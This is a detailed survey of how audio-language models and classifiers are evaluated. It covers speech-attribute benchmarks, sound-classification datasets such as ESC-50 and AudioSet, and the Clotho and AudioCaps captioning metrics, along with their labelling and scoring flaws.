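*SAKURA* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested four attributes of a recording with 500 direct questions on each. The researchers ran one cascade that passed on only the transcript and another that added Qwen2-Audio's written description of the sound. The last column gives the best audio-language model for each attribute. The paper has no human score.

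| Attribute | Chance | Transcript | Transcript and description | Best audio-language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 50% | 24.2% | 85.0% | 88.4% |
| Language | 25% | 93.6% | 93.4% | 98.2% |
| Emotion | 25% | 21.4% | 60.0% | 64.2% |
| Animal | 25% | 30.8% | 78.0% | 92.2% |

A transcript in Korean shows that the speaker spoke Korean, so the language questions test little beyond speech recognition, while the other three types of question test more. The 24.2% score on gender is far below chance, probably because the language model often declined to choose when it had no evidence, and the scoring rules count that as an error.

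The description column shows that text can convey much of what a transcript omits, if a system writes it down. Text can also convey stress. Yosha and colleagues built a cascade whose recogniser marks the stressed words, and GPT-4o scored 83.4% from those transcripts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. These enriched cascades may be useful products, but they cannot serve as controls because their language models receive information about the sound.

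*MMSU* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers speech more broadly, with 5,000 four-option questions in 47 tasks. Random guessing would score about 25%, and 15 students who answered a sample of 1,000 questions scored 89.7%. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 60.7%, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 60.6%.

Qwen2.5-Omni's average combines very uneven scores. It scored 88.0% on reasoning about meaning, above the human 82.2%. It scored 39.4% on perceiving features of the voice, such as pitch, speed or the speaker's identity, which was the best of the 22 models but far below the human 92.9%. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

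Some low scores on speaker traits reflect a developer's policy. GPT-4o's audio version tended to refuse questions about gender and identity in MMSU, and SAKURA omits the model's gender result for the same reason. MMSU counts a refusal as a wrong answer, but a refusal does not show whether the model can tell a man's voice from a woman's.

### The same words in different voices

Another approach is to keep the words fixed, or make them conflict with the tone, so that a model can't infer the emotion from them. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, did this in the LISTEN benchmark, which has 7,939 questions. The table gives the best score from the recording alone in each condition, and two baselines.

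| Condition | Random guess | Always the most common emotion | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 12.5% | 16.9% | 34.9% |
| Words and voice agree | 6.7% | 26.5% | 42.4% |
| Words and voice conflict, as in sarcasm | 10.0% | 39.0% | 38.5% |
| No words, only sounds such as laughs and sighs | 12.5% | 32.6% | 22.7% |

In the last two conditions, no model did better than a program that always gives the most common emotion. This is a demanding baseline because the models weren't told which emotion was most common, but the scores still give little evidence that they can recognise sarcasm or a sigh. Even when words and voice agreed, the voice added little. Qwen3-Omni scored 38.7% from the text and 42.4% from the recording.

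Adding a transcript to the recording sometimes lowered a model's score. When the words were neutral but the voice was emotional, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.0% from the recording alone and 19.8% when it also had the transcript. The words "It's eleven o'clock" express no emotion, and seeing them in writing apparently made the model more likely to answer "neutral". Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 34.9% to 41.7% with the transcript. Chen and colleagues report no human score, and people disagree about the emotion in short clips, so it is unclear how far the models are from the best score that could realistically be expected.

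A wrong answer about tone does not show where the model lost the information. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, traced it through several models using recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered. They fitted simple classifiers to the models' internal layers and tested them on speakers left out of the fitting. At the best encoder layers, the classifiers identified the style 82 to 85% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance. But when the researchers asked the models to describe the tone, Qwen2.5-Omni was right 53.7% of the time, Chroma 22.6% and Qwen2-Audio 19.7%.

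Some of the shortfall may come from scoring, since the researchers had to map free descriptions onto seven labels, but that can't explain the contrast between models. Qwen2.5-Omni identified 94% of the whispers and Qwen2-Audio about 1%. For "Go to hell!", Chroma answered "angry" in all seven styles, even when the speaker whispered or laughed. Qwen2-Audio named the same tone for every style in 31% of the sentences, and Qwen2.5-Omni did so in fewer than 1%.

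Koduru and colleagues think Qwen2.5-Omni uses style more than Qwen2-Audio does because its training to produce speech preserves information about style in its language model. Their measurements fit this poorly. The classifiers recovered the style 78 to 80% of the time from the later layers of Qwen2-Audio, but 74% from the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni. The difference therefore seems to lie in how the models form their answers.

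Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, reached a similar conclusion with four models. They used recordings of sentences with the same or nearly the same words, spoken either as a question or a statement, or with different emotions. For comparison, they gave each model the transcript alone, and the transcript with a written note about the tone. The right category could be read from the language model's late layers in eight of the 11 combinations of model and test. In seven of those eight, the model did worse with the recording than with the transcript and note, so it made better use of a written description of the tone than of its own representation.

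The researchers also altered the internal state directly, which shifted the answers towards the chosen tone. The representation can therefore influence the answer, but the change biased the model towards one category and did not restore the right answer case by case. One model, Phi-4, had a different problem, because its encoder lost much of the information about emotion before the sound reached the language model.

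### When the words are enough

These omissions are arguably not a flaw in speech recognition tests. WER is meant to measure how accurately a system writes down what people say, which is what users need for dictation or for searching an archive of interviews. Subtitles also omit tone, but viewers can still hear it.

The cascade results support this reply. Billa concludes that in most deployed uses, current audio-language models are "expensive cascades", and that they are worse cascades in noise. When other voices were as loud as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy at classifying opinions as positive or negative fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, while the Whisper cascade's fell by 2.6 points. Gemini went from two points ahead of the cascade in quiet conditions to almost six points behind.

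Exact words also matter for many commands. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives an example in which an audio-language model correctly identified a request for music but replaced "rap" with "rock". A correct transcript helps a cascade get such details right. In another example, the recogniser transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade chose the wrong device and action.

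Context can also make up for some of what the transcript omits. If the previous speaker asked "Did she steal the jewels?", a reader can guess where the stress falls in "She stole the money". *Knowing What to Stress* (2026) gave text-only models a sentence and the conversation before it, and asked which word the speaker should stress. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the intended word 88.1% of the time, or 76.1% by a stricter measure. StressTest presents sentences without context, and its annotators chose sentences with more than one reading. Its scores therefore show that models can miss stress, but not how often this would matter in ordinary conversation.

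WER can be defended as a measure of transcription, but not as a sign of wider understanding. How much this matters depends on how the transcript is used. A company that sorts complaints by transcript alone may file a sarcastic "great, that's exactly what I needed" under satisfied customers, and a lower WER would not correct the mistake.

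## Naming sounds from a fixed list: ESC-50, AudioSet, VocalSound and CochlScene

In sound classification, a model must choose the correct label for a recording from a fixed list. Transcripts help as little here as they did on SAKURA's animal questions. In *Auditing generative audio calls for known-task audio-LLM evaluation*, Geng (2026) reports that a text-only language model given transcripts of ten kinds of animal sound reached 14.0% accuracy, while Qwen2-Audio, given the recordings, reached 78.5%.

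Four datasets show how much these tests vary.

| Dataset | Recordings | Labels | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | 2,000 five-second clips from the sound-sharing site Freesound | 50 everyday sounds, one per clip | Accuracy |
| AudioSet | About 2.1 million ten-second YouTube clips | 527 sounds, often several per clip | Mean average precision |
| VocalSound | 21,024 recordings of people coughing, laughing and so on | 6 vocal sounds, one per clip | Accuracy |
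| CochlScene | 76,115 ten-second phone recordings | 13 places, one per clip | Accuracy or F-score |

### ESC-50

The classes in Piczak's *ESC-50* fall into five groups: animals, nature, human sounds other than speech, sounds inside the home, and city noise. Each class has 40 clips. Researchers divide the clips into five parts, train a classifier on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. Clips from the same original recording always stay in the same part.

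People who took the ESC-50 test in a crowdsourcing experiment got 81.3% right. The best of Piczak's first simple classifiers got 44.3% in 2015, but neural networks had passed the human score by 2017. The top model on Piczak's list now has 98.25%, three clips ahead of second place at 98.10%. *Can Tokens Compete?* (2026) reports 95.5% and 95.8% for two older encoders, AST and BEATs, with only a simple classifier fitted to their output.

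The human score depends heavily on the list. *Environment Sound Classification using Multiple Feature Channels* (2019) reports that people scored 95.7% on ESC-10, a subset with ten of the classes. The full list includes a washing machine, a vacuum cleaner, an engine and an aeroplane, which are probably hard to tell apart in a five-second clip.

Some of the models' lead over people may come from a flaw in the recordings. Piczak warns that contributors had already processed some of the files, mostly by cutting off certain frequencies, and that this processing may differ between classes. A classifier could learn that clips without high frequencies tend to belong to a certain class. Piczak left the flaw in place to keep new scores comparable with old ones.

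This can't easily explain the whole lead, because some models beat people on ESC-50 without training on it. CLAP models turn recordings and texts into vectors and choose the label whose vector is closest to the recording's. *Improving Audio Classification by Transitioning from Zero- to Few-Shot* (2025) lists 94.8% for a 2023 version that had not trained on the dataset, and 98.3% after training on it. However, Freesound is public, so such models may have trained on some of the same recordings from another source.

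### AudioSet and mean average precision

*Audio Set*, by Gemmeke, Ellis and colleagues, describes how a Google team built a hierarchy of 632 sound categories, starting from web phrases of the form "sounds, such as X and Y". Automatic methods then proposed YouTube clips that might contain each sound. Up to three people rated each clip, and a majority decided whether a label applied. The raters also saw the video, because they found the task far more difficult from sound alone. Some labels may therefore depend on visual details that a model can't get from the audio.

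Because a clip can have several labels, researchers score models on AudioSet by mean average precision, or mAP. The model gives every clip a score for every label. For each label, researchers rank the clips from highest to lowest score. The precision at a given clip is the share of clips with the label among that clip and those ranked above it. The label's average precision is the mean of the precisions at the clips that have the label, and mAP is the mean of the average precisions over all labels.

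Suppose there are five clips, and a model's ranking for "dog" puts the two clips with dogs first and third. The precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so the average precision for "dog" is 0.83. If the only clip with a siren comes fourth in the ranking for "siren", the average precision for that label is 1/4, or 0.25. The mAP is the mean of these two values, 0.54.

mAP measures how well a model ranks clips for each label, averaged across labels, so a score of 0.54 does not mean that the model is right 54% of the time. A random ranking of AudioSet's clips scores about 0.005, because the average label applies to only about one clip in 200. Gemmeke and colleagues' first classifier reached 0.314, with 0.896 for "Music" and 0.020 for "Rattle". By late 2019, the classifier in *PANNs* had reached 0.431. The metric suits classifiers better than language models, because a model that only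 writes out a few labels gives no scores for ranking the clips.

AudioSet's test set is also shrinking, because Google publishes links to videos instead of the recordings themselves, and people delete the videos. It originally had 20,383 clips. Google could still find 16,996 when it added more detailed labels in 2021, and *AudioFM* (2026) used 16,103. Scores from different years therefore come from different sets of clips.

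### Wrong and missing labels

In the original ratings, 76.2% of the votes were unanimous, but raters can agree on the wrong meaning of a label. Ellis (2017), in *Announcing AudioSet*, reports that raters applied "Dribble", meant for unevenly flowing water, to basketballs, and "Roll", meant for rolling objects, to drum rolls. Google found these errors by having experts check ten clips for most classes, and began to re-rate the worst classes. According to the AudioSet download page, the re-rating is about half complete. *What is the ground truth?* (2021) reports an estimated label error above 50% for 30% of the classes.

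Missing labels are a separate problem. Raters considered only the labels that the automatic methods had proposed, at most ten per clip. Fonseca, Hershey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Addressing Missing Labels in Large-Scale Sound Event Recognition* that all other labels count as absent, although nobody listened for them. They used a classifier to find suspicious "absent" labels, then listened to some of those clips for a few classes and found that most contained the sound.

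People also overlook sounds in a mixture. In *Crowdsourcing strong labels for sound event detection* (2021), annotators labelled artificial mixtures whose contents the researchers knew. Of the labels assigned by majority vote, 98% were correct, but they covered only 52% of the sounds. *Semantic Proximity Alignment* (2023) compared AudioSet's labels with new human judgements of whether a particular sound was present in each of 100 clips. At least three listeners heard the sound in 71 clips, but the labels listed it in only 37. The researchers chose the classes on which two versions of their model differed most, so the gap is probably smaller across the whole dataset.

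A missing label lowers the score of a model that finds the sound. If the second clip in the "dog" ranking also contains a dog that nobody labelled, the model has ranked all three dog clips at the top and should get an average precision of 1, but it still gets 0.83.

Wrong labels can also raise a score. *Weakly Labelled AudioSet Tagging with Attention Neural Networks* (2019) reports an average precision of 0.754 for "harpsichord", although only 40% of the harpsichord clips that experts checked were correctly labelled. The classifier may have got credit for reproducing mistakes in the references, as some speech recognisers have. For "hiccup", all the checked labels were correct, but the average precision was 0.076.

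In *AudioSet-R*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2025) relabelled AudioSet with a chain of AI models. The table shows the mAP of five classifiers trained on the original labels and scored against each set of labels.

| Classifier | Original test labels | New test labels |
|---|---|---|
| AudioMAE | 0.341 | 0.312 |
| CNN14 | 0.263 | 0.234 |
| CNN6 | 0.253 | 0.231 |
| SSAST | 0.253 | 0.260 |
| AST | 0.098 | 0.108 |

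SSAST ranks narrowly fourth on the original labels but second on the new ones, although the classifiers are the same. Su and colleagues consider the new labels better, partly because classifiers trained on them score higher when tested against them. But those classifiers did worse against the original labels, and consistent mistakes in the new labels would also produce both results.

### VocalSound

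For *Vocalsound*, Gong, Yu and Glass (2022) paid 3,365 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to record themselves laughing, sighing, coughing, sneezing, sniffing and clearing their throats. The labels are reliable because each person knew which sound to make, but the sounds are acted. Software rejected recordings that contained speech or clearly didn't match the label, and the researchers removed more low-quality recordings from the test set by hand.

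Their baseline classifier classified 90.5% of the recordings correctly, with 91.9% for women and 89.2% for men. They don't report how well people do. In 2026, Geng tested newer systems on 240 of the recordings.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 16.7% |
| Whisper's transcript and a text-only language model | 29.6% |
| AST, trained on AudioSet | 40.4% |
| CLAP, without training on VocalSound | 76.2% |
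| MOSS-Audio | 80.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83.8% |
| WavLM with a small trained classifier | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 88.3% |

A general audio-language model adds little when the task is to recognise six known sounds and labelled training examples are available. The best one classified only seven more clips correctly than a speech encoder with a small classifier. A system that combined the transcript with two such encoders scored 92.1%, and adding audio-language models raised this to 92.5%, a difference of one clip.

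AST scored low mainly because its AudioSet labels were a poor way to extract the information in its encoder's output. When Geng fitted a new classifier to that output using VocalSound recordings, accuracy rose from 40.4% to 81.7%.

### CochlScene

For *CochlScene* (Jeong and Park, 2022), 831 people, mostly in Korea, used a phone app to record places such as buses, cafés, kitchens and parks. The test set contains only recordings by people who contributed nothing to the training set. Jeong and Park left out places that are hard to define or have few distinctive sounds, such as car parks and bakeries, and places that require permission to record, such as factories.

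The remaining labels overlap. Listeners checked each recording for some clue to the place, but they accepted a café recording that could equally have come from a restaurant. They also judged each recording as a whole, usually about a minute of audio, before the researchers cut it into ten-second files, so some files may contain no clue to the place.

Jeong and Park's baseline had an average F-score of 0.655. The F-score combines precision, the share of files given a label that really have it, and recall, the share of files with that label that the model finds. The baseline scored 0.844 on cars and 0.336 on crowded indoor spaces. It mistook 152 crowded indoor files for cafés but only 34 café files for crowded indoor spaces, possibly because the sound of a coffee machine identifies a café, while crowded indoor spaces have no comparable sound. Without a human score, it is unclear how much of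 the error is avoidable.

In 2023, Chu and colleagues reported that Qwen-Audio had achieved the best results up to then on both CochlScene and VocalSound. They did not fine-tune it for either test, but its general training had included classifying vocal sounds and places. Places remain harder to classify than vocal sounds on AIR-Bench, a newer and broader test, where three models in *WavLink* (2026) scored 71 to 75% on vocal sounds but only 41 to 44% on places.

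### How a language model takes the test

A traditional classifier has one output for each label, but a language model can write any text, so researchers often put the labels in the prompt. One instruction in *Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions* (2026) tells the model to pick the best-fitting label and answer with only that label. The list helps the model by ruling out every other sound. Small changes to the list can also affect results, as López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025) found in *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation* when they reordered or rephrased the options.

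Wording affects CLAP models too, although they don't generate text. In *CLAP* (2022), accuracy on ESC-50 was 78.6% with "i can hear" before each label and 82.6% with "this is a sound of". One of Geng's combined systems scored between 79.2% and 85.0% on VocalSound, depending on the prompt. These differences are larger than the gaps between many neighbouring systems in a ranking.

Jo and colleagues found that simple classifiers scored higher than models answering by letter on musical notes, and the same gap appears on these tests. With one encoder, the classifier got 95% on ESC-10 and 88% on VocalSound, while the complete model, choosing a letter, got 50% and 52%. They had trained the models on transcription, captioning and emotion, not on choosing a letter, so the gap may be smaller in commercial systems.

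Alternatively, the model can answer freely, and the evaluator then matches its words to a label. *Long-Term Memory-Guided Enhancement for Target Perception in Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes asking the model for the main sound, then searching its answer for keywords such as "violin" or "fiddle". An answer that matches no category, or more than one, counts as wrong. If "dog" and "car" were both categories, "a dog barking as a car passes" would score zero even if both were audible.

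A second language model can judge the answer instead. In *Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?* (2026), the judge compares the answer with the true label and accepts synonyms. It scores the broad type and the exact source separately, so "an animal" can earn some credit when the label is a particular animal. But its instructions include no penalty for naming extra sounds, so a model that lists many possibilities may score well.

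### What the list omits

ESC-50 has no label for a doorbell. Every clip in the test matches a label on the list, so the score doesn't measure whether a model can recognize that a sound is missing from it. An alarm system or hearing aid would pick up unlisted sounds constantly.

Giving each clip a single label also implies that it contains only one sound. *FoleySet* (2026) notes that ESC-50 doesn't ensure that the target sound is free of background noise, so a model may name a sound that is audible in the clip and still be marked wrong. According to *VGGSounder* (2025), when annotators re-examined VGGSound, a set of YouTube clips with one label each, they added an average of 1.39 labels per clip.

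AudioSet allows several labels per clip but originally gave no times, so "dog" and "siren" apply whether the dog barked before, during or after the siren. *The Benefit of Temporally-Strong Labels in Audio Event Classification* (Hershey, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) added start and end times, precise to about a tenth of a second, to part of the dataset. These labels can show which sound came first, but not whether the siren made the dog bark.

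AudioSet's designers deliberately left out causes because they wanted categories that people could recognise by sound alone. The list has "thump", for example, rather than "bare foot stamping on a wooden floor". This makes the labels more consistent, but a model can score well without identifying what caused the sound. Free-text descriptions, as in Clotho, can include causes and the order of events.

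The labels and scores also leave out uncertainty. AudioSet's raters could answer "unsure", but the published dataset contains only the labels they judged present. In CochlScene, a model that assigns equal probability to a café and a restaurant must still choose one, and if it chooses wrongly, it gets the same score as a model that answered "bus".

### Other sounds and other recordings

High accuracy on familiar labels may not extend to a new one. *SCENEBench* (2026) tested models on 4,006 clips of coughs, cries, laughs, sneezes and yawns, asking them to choose from those five labels. An Audio Flamingo model correctly labelled 98.0% of the laughs and at least 90% of the coughs, cries and sneezes, but none of the 214 yawns. Its overall accuracy was about 89% because yawns made up only 5% of the clips. GPT-4o recognised 87.9% of the yawns, so most of them could be identified from the recordings.

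Vocal sounds are also harder to find among other noises. Gong and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out laughs, sighs, coughs and sneezes in FSD50K, a dataset of varied Freesound recordings. Its mAP on the four sounds was 0.41, and rose to 0.59 when they added VocalSound's acted recordings to the training data. Even allowing for the different metric, 0.59 is modest beside the 90.5% accuracy on VocalSound itself.

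*Can Tokens Compete?* studies how to recognize wildlife in field recordings. It uses ESC-50 to check that encoders work properly, but cautions that the scores do not show how the encoders rank on the field recordings. Neither comparison isolates the effect of recording conditions, because the sounds and the task change too. Recording the same sounds with several microphones and at several distances would be a cleaner test, as the makers of AISHELL-2 did for speech with three devices.

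## Clotho: describing everyday sounds in a sentence

Clotho consists of 4,981 recordings of everyday sounds, each with five one-sentence descriptions. Researchers usually test audio captioning on Clotho and AudioCaps. A caption can express things that a list of labels can't, such as the order of events, but captions are hard to score because many different ones can be right for the same recording. The traditional metrics match human judges' preferences between two machine-written captions of a Clotho clip only slightly more often than chance.

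### From 12,000 files to 4,981 clips

Drossos, Lipping and Virtanen (2019) built *Clotho* from Freesound, which also supplied the clips in ESC-50. They drew 12,000 files at random from lossless recordings of at least CD quality that lasted between ten seconds and five minutes and had no tags for speech, music or sound effects. The first sentence of each file's description also had to be free of spelling mistakes, which they took as a sign that the file's tags were reliable too. They then trimmed silence from both ends and kept the 9,000 files that were still longer than 15 seconds.

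To make the sounds varied, Clotho generated a million random sets of 5,000 files and kept the set with the most even spread of tags. The most common tags were still "ambient", "water", "nature" and "birds". Clotho took an excerpt of 15 to 30 seconds from each file longer than 30 seconds, choosing the stretch with the most sound energy to avoid clips in which nothing happens.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the captions in three steps. Five people described each clip in 8 to 20 words. Other workers corrected or rephrased these captions, giving each clip ten in total. Three more people listened to the clip and rated all ten for accuracy and fluency, and the team kept the best five.

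Clotho's caption writers received only the audio. Drossos and colleagues argue that a label or video would reveal the source, so workers might describe what they knew or saw instead of what they heard. Their example is rattling plastic, which a listener could mistake for a crackling fire. Clotho's reference captions therefore describe what a listener heard, which may not match the sound's actual source.

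A second version, released for a 2021 competition, has 6,972 clips. *Investigations in Audio Captioning* (Kothinti and Emmanouilidou, 2022) reports that the public test set has 1,045 clips, as it did in the first version. Clotho-AQA, a separate test, uses Clotho clips for question answering.

### What the makers took out

The filter for speech covered tags such as "speak" and "woman", but some speech got through, and some workers wrote down what people in the clips were saying. The team had extra annotators delete the transcribed speech, along with comments about it such as "French" or "foreign", and rephrase the captions. If a caption then had fewer than eight words and no good spare was available, the team dropped the clip, which is why Clotho has 4,981 clips and not 5,000.

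Drossos and colleagues define audio captioning as a task that does not involve transcription, so quoted speech would belong in a different test. But removing it from the captions also means that Clotho can't test whether a model connects what people say with other sounds. If a loudspeaker announces that a train is cancelled and a crowd groans, the reference captions could mention a voice and a crowd, but not the cancellation that explains the groan.

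The paper gives no separate reason for excluding music and sound effects. Because Clotho leaves them out, its scores are weak evidence of whether a model can identify instruments or genres, or recognise edited and synthetic sounds.

The team also removed names, such as the cleaning brand Windex, from the captions. A model that correctly recognised Big Ben would be scored against reference captions that could only mention a clock or a bell.

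Finally, an annotator who saw the captions but did not hear the clips replaced words that appeared in only one clip's captions with synonyms already in the dataset. Because each clip belongs to a single split, such a word would appear either only in training, where learning it would not help on the test, or only in testing, where a model trained on Clotho could not have learned it. The replacements make the test fairer to small systems trained only on Clotho, but they also remove the most specific vocabulary, so the test can't measure whether a model knows the exact word for an unusual sound.

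Even the words that remain vary widely in frequency. Kothinti and Emmanouilidou counted 4,300 different words in Clotho, but the 1,000 most common make up about 98% of the text. Their baseline model used only 298 different words. When they changed the training to encourage rarer words, the model used 415, but its score fell on CIDEr, one of the main captioning metrics, and stayed almost the same on FENSE, a newer one.

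### AudioCaps

AudioCaps has about 46,000 clips of up to ten seconds from AudioSet. *A Comprehensive Survey of Automated Audio Captioning* (Xu, Wu and Yu, 2022) reports that each training clip has one caption and each test clip has five. The annotators received the AudioSet labels and the video as hints. The dataset's creators left out labels such as "inside small room", which they thought people could not identify without the video.

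These hints probably make the captions more accurate about the sources of sounds. An annotator who can see a plastic bag won't write that a fire is crackling. But a reference caption may include something nobody could know from the sound, and a model would lose points for leaving it out. The hints may also make captions more alike, since every annotator of a clip saw the same labels.

The AudioCaps test set is shrinking, like AudioSet's. Labbé, Pellegrini and Pinquier (2022), in *Is my automatic audio captioning system so bad?*, could obtain only 912 of its 975 clips. Clotho avoids this problem because its makers distribute the audio files directly.

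### From matching words to SPIDEr

The oldest captioning metrics come from machine translation and text summarisation, and count shared n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. BLEU measures what share of the model's n-grams also appear in the references. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words shared by the model's caption and a reference, and METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches.

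CIDEr, developed for image captions, gives more weight to n-grams (runs of one to four words) that are rare in the dataset. The weight depends on the logarithm of the total number of clips divided by the number whose references contain the n-gram. In a test set of 1,045 clips, a word found in the references of 500 clips would have a weight of ln(1,045/500), or 0.74, and a word found in only five would have 5.34. CIDEr turns each sentence into a list of these weights and measures how closely the model's list matches that of each reference. It does this separately for each n-gram length, averages the results and multiplies by 10.

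SPICE breaks captions into objects, attributes and relations. "Heavy rain falls on a tin roof" might give five items: rain, roof, heavy rain, tin roof, and rain falling on a roof. The caption "rain falls on a roof" has three of them and nothing else, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 60%. SPICE combines the two in an F-score, which here is 0.75.

SPIDEr is the mean of CIDEr and SPICE. Chu and colleagues reported a CIDEr of 0.441 and a SPICE of 0.136 on Clotho for Qwen-Audio in 2023:

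SPIDEr = (0.441 + 0.136) / 2 ≈ 0.288

Labbé and colleagues point out that CIDEr can reach 10 and SPICE only 1, so the maximum SPIDEr is 5.5. CIDEr contributes about three quarters of Qwen-Audio's SPIDEr score. A 10% improvement in its CIDEr score would raise SPIDEr by 0.022, compared with 0.007 for a 10% improvement in SPICE.

Until 2022, SPIDEr was the official metric of the captioning task in DCASE, an annual competition in sound recognition. According to *Improving Audio Captioning Models with Fine-grained Audio Features, Text Embedding Supervision* (2023), the organisers then switched to SPIDEr-FL, which cuts a caption's score by 90% if software flags it as ungrammatical.

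### How a false caption can win

Suppose the reference is "a dog barks while rain falls on a metal roof", and two models produce these captions:

| Caption | Words also in the reference | Two-word runs also in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| "a cat meows while rain falls on a metal roof" | 8 of 10 | 6 of 9 |
| "barking can be heard during a downpour on a tin roof" | 4 of 11 | 1 of 10 |

The first caption names the wrong animal but scores far higher on word overlap than the second, which describes the scene correctly. CIDEr would probably still rank the first caption higher, because it also contains distinctive phrases such as "metal roof". Five references help, since one of them may use the model's wording, but they can't cover every way of describing a scene.

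*Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. The reference describes crackling paper and a woman speaking. The accurate caption "Young woman speaking with crinkling noise" got a CIDEr of 0.11 and a SPICE of 0. A false caption that replaced the paper with wind got 0.41 and 0.44. Adding the meaningless ending "and in the" to it raised its CIDEr to 0.64.

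Changing a single word can also change a score greatly. For one AudioCaps clip, the references describe a man speaking and a goat bleating. Labbé and colleagues found that "a man speaks and a sheep bleats" had a SPIDEr score of 0.344, while "a woman speaks and a goat bleats" scored 1.259. Each caption gets one of the two sources wrong, but "goat" is rarer than "man", so matching it adds much more to the score. A caption that got both wrong scored 0.190.

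### Which caption people prefer

Zhou and colleagues were the first to check the metrics against human judgements of audio captions. They asked people to rate captions from 1 to 4, but the raters barely agreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.18 on Clotho and 0.23 on AudioCaps. The researchers then showed four raters two captions of the same clip and asked which was better. Kappa rose, but only to 0.48 on Clotho and 0.33 on AudioCaps.

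Raters compared 1,750 pairs of captions from Clotho and 1,671 from AudioCaps. A metric agrees with them on a pair if it gives the higher score to the caption that most of them preferred, so guessing would score about 50%. Pairs with evenly split votes were excluded from the scoring. Later researchers used the same pairs to test their own metrics.

| Metric | Clotho, all pairs | Clotho, two machine captions | AudioCaps, all pairs |
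|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 56.3% | 48.9% | 59.7% |
| BLEU (up to four words) | 60.5% | 53.2% | 61.6% |
| CIDEr | 63.2% | 56.0% | 71.0% |
| SPIDEr | 64.2% | 57.0% | – |
| FENSE | 75.7% | 72.8% | 85.3% |
| MACE | 79.0% | 77.0% | 88.1% |
| CLAIR-A with GPT-4o | 79.7% | 77.9% | 86.6% |

The overall figures make every metric look better than it is, because some pairs include a caption written for a different recording, and even BLEU gets about nine in ten of those right. Pairs in which both captions are machine-generated matter most for comparing models, and on those SPICE does no better than guessing. These figures are for single clips, but over a whole test set some of the errors should cancel out, so SPIDEr can still detect a large difference between two systems.

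Zhou and colleagues' FENSE uses a language model to turn each caption into a vector that represents its meaning. It compares the generated caption's vector with those of the references, so a paraphrase can score well. If a second model detects an error, such as an unfinished sentence, FENSE divides the score by ten. But FENSE still doesn't use the recording. Dixit, Deshmukh and Raj (2024) note in *MACE* that it would give similar scores to captions describing an applauding crowd and a silent one, because the sentences are so alike.

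The MACE metric uses a CLAP model to measure a caption's similarity to the recording, averages that with its similarity to the references, and then applies a smaller penalty for bad grammar. Without any references, its scores still matched human judgments on 76.8% of the Clotho pairs and 82.6% of the AudioCaps pairs. The Clotho result is slightly better than FENSE's with four human captions as references.

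*CLAIR-A* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that a caption describes the same sound as the references, and to explain the rating. GPT-4o often gives two captions the same rating, which counts as a failure to choose. On Clotho, its ratings alone agreed with people 68.3% of the time. Breaking ties at random raised this to 77.6%, and breaking them with FENSE raised it to 79.7%. CLAIR-A's lead over MACE on Clotho is only about a dozen caption pairs, and with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge it scored 77.4%, below MACE.

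A metric that agrees better with people can still miss some kinds of error. Kothinti and Emmanouilidou altered human captions in two ways and checked which version each metric scored higher. In one test, they replaced "followed by" with "and", which only loses the order of events, or swapped the events, which makes the order wrong. A good metric should score the vague caption higher than the false one. They ran similar tests with foreground and background sounds, and with a randomly chosen wrong verb. FENSE was the most consistent. ROUGE did well on the order of events but badly on the wrong verbs, because it was more sensitive to harmless changes in word order.

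*BRACE* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well newer models could predict which of two captions people would prefer, given the recording but no reference captions. The pairs came from both datasets and included captions from more recent systems. The best CLAP-based metric had an F1 score of 70.01, and the best audio-language model, Audio Flamingo 2, had 63.19. GPT-4o's audio version got only 55.24, but it was far better at spotting plainly false captions, scoring 96.37 on a second test in which one caption had a noun replaced by a wrong one.

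That may partly reflect how much people disagree. Guo's team discarded clips whose human captions differed too much, then had three annotators judge each remaining pair of captions. Only 62.6% of the Clotho pairs had at least two annotators choosing the same caption and none choosing the other. The benchmark leaves out the rest, so its scores cover the pairs where people find the choice relatively easy.

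### Human captions as a yardstick

If people describe the same clip in different words, human captions should also score badly against each other. Labbé and colleagues tested this by scoring each reference caption against the other four for the same clip. The average SPIDEr score was 0.573 on Clotho and 0.564 on AudioCaps, about a tenth of the theoretical maximum.

Models still score well below the human score on Clotho. The table includes the 2023 DCASE competition winner's score, reported in *Semantic-Aware Confidence Calibration for Automated Audio Captioning* (2025), and two scores from *Enhancing Audio Captioning with Auxiliary AudioSet Semantics* (2026), which presents a compact captioning model.

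| Captions | SPIDEr on Clotho | SPIDEr on AudioCaps |
|---|---|---|
| Human, against the other four references | 0.573 | 0.564 |
| Best system by 2022 | 0.320 | 0.465 |
| DCASE winner, 2023 (SPIDEr-FL) | 0.326 | – |
| Qwen-Audio, 2023 | 0.288 | – |
| Compact model, 2026 | 0.285 | 0.470 |
| Language model given only predicted sound labels | 0.095 | 0.103 |

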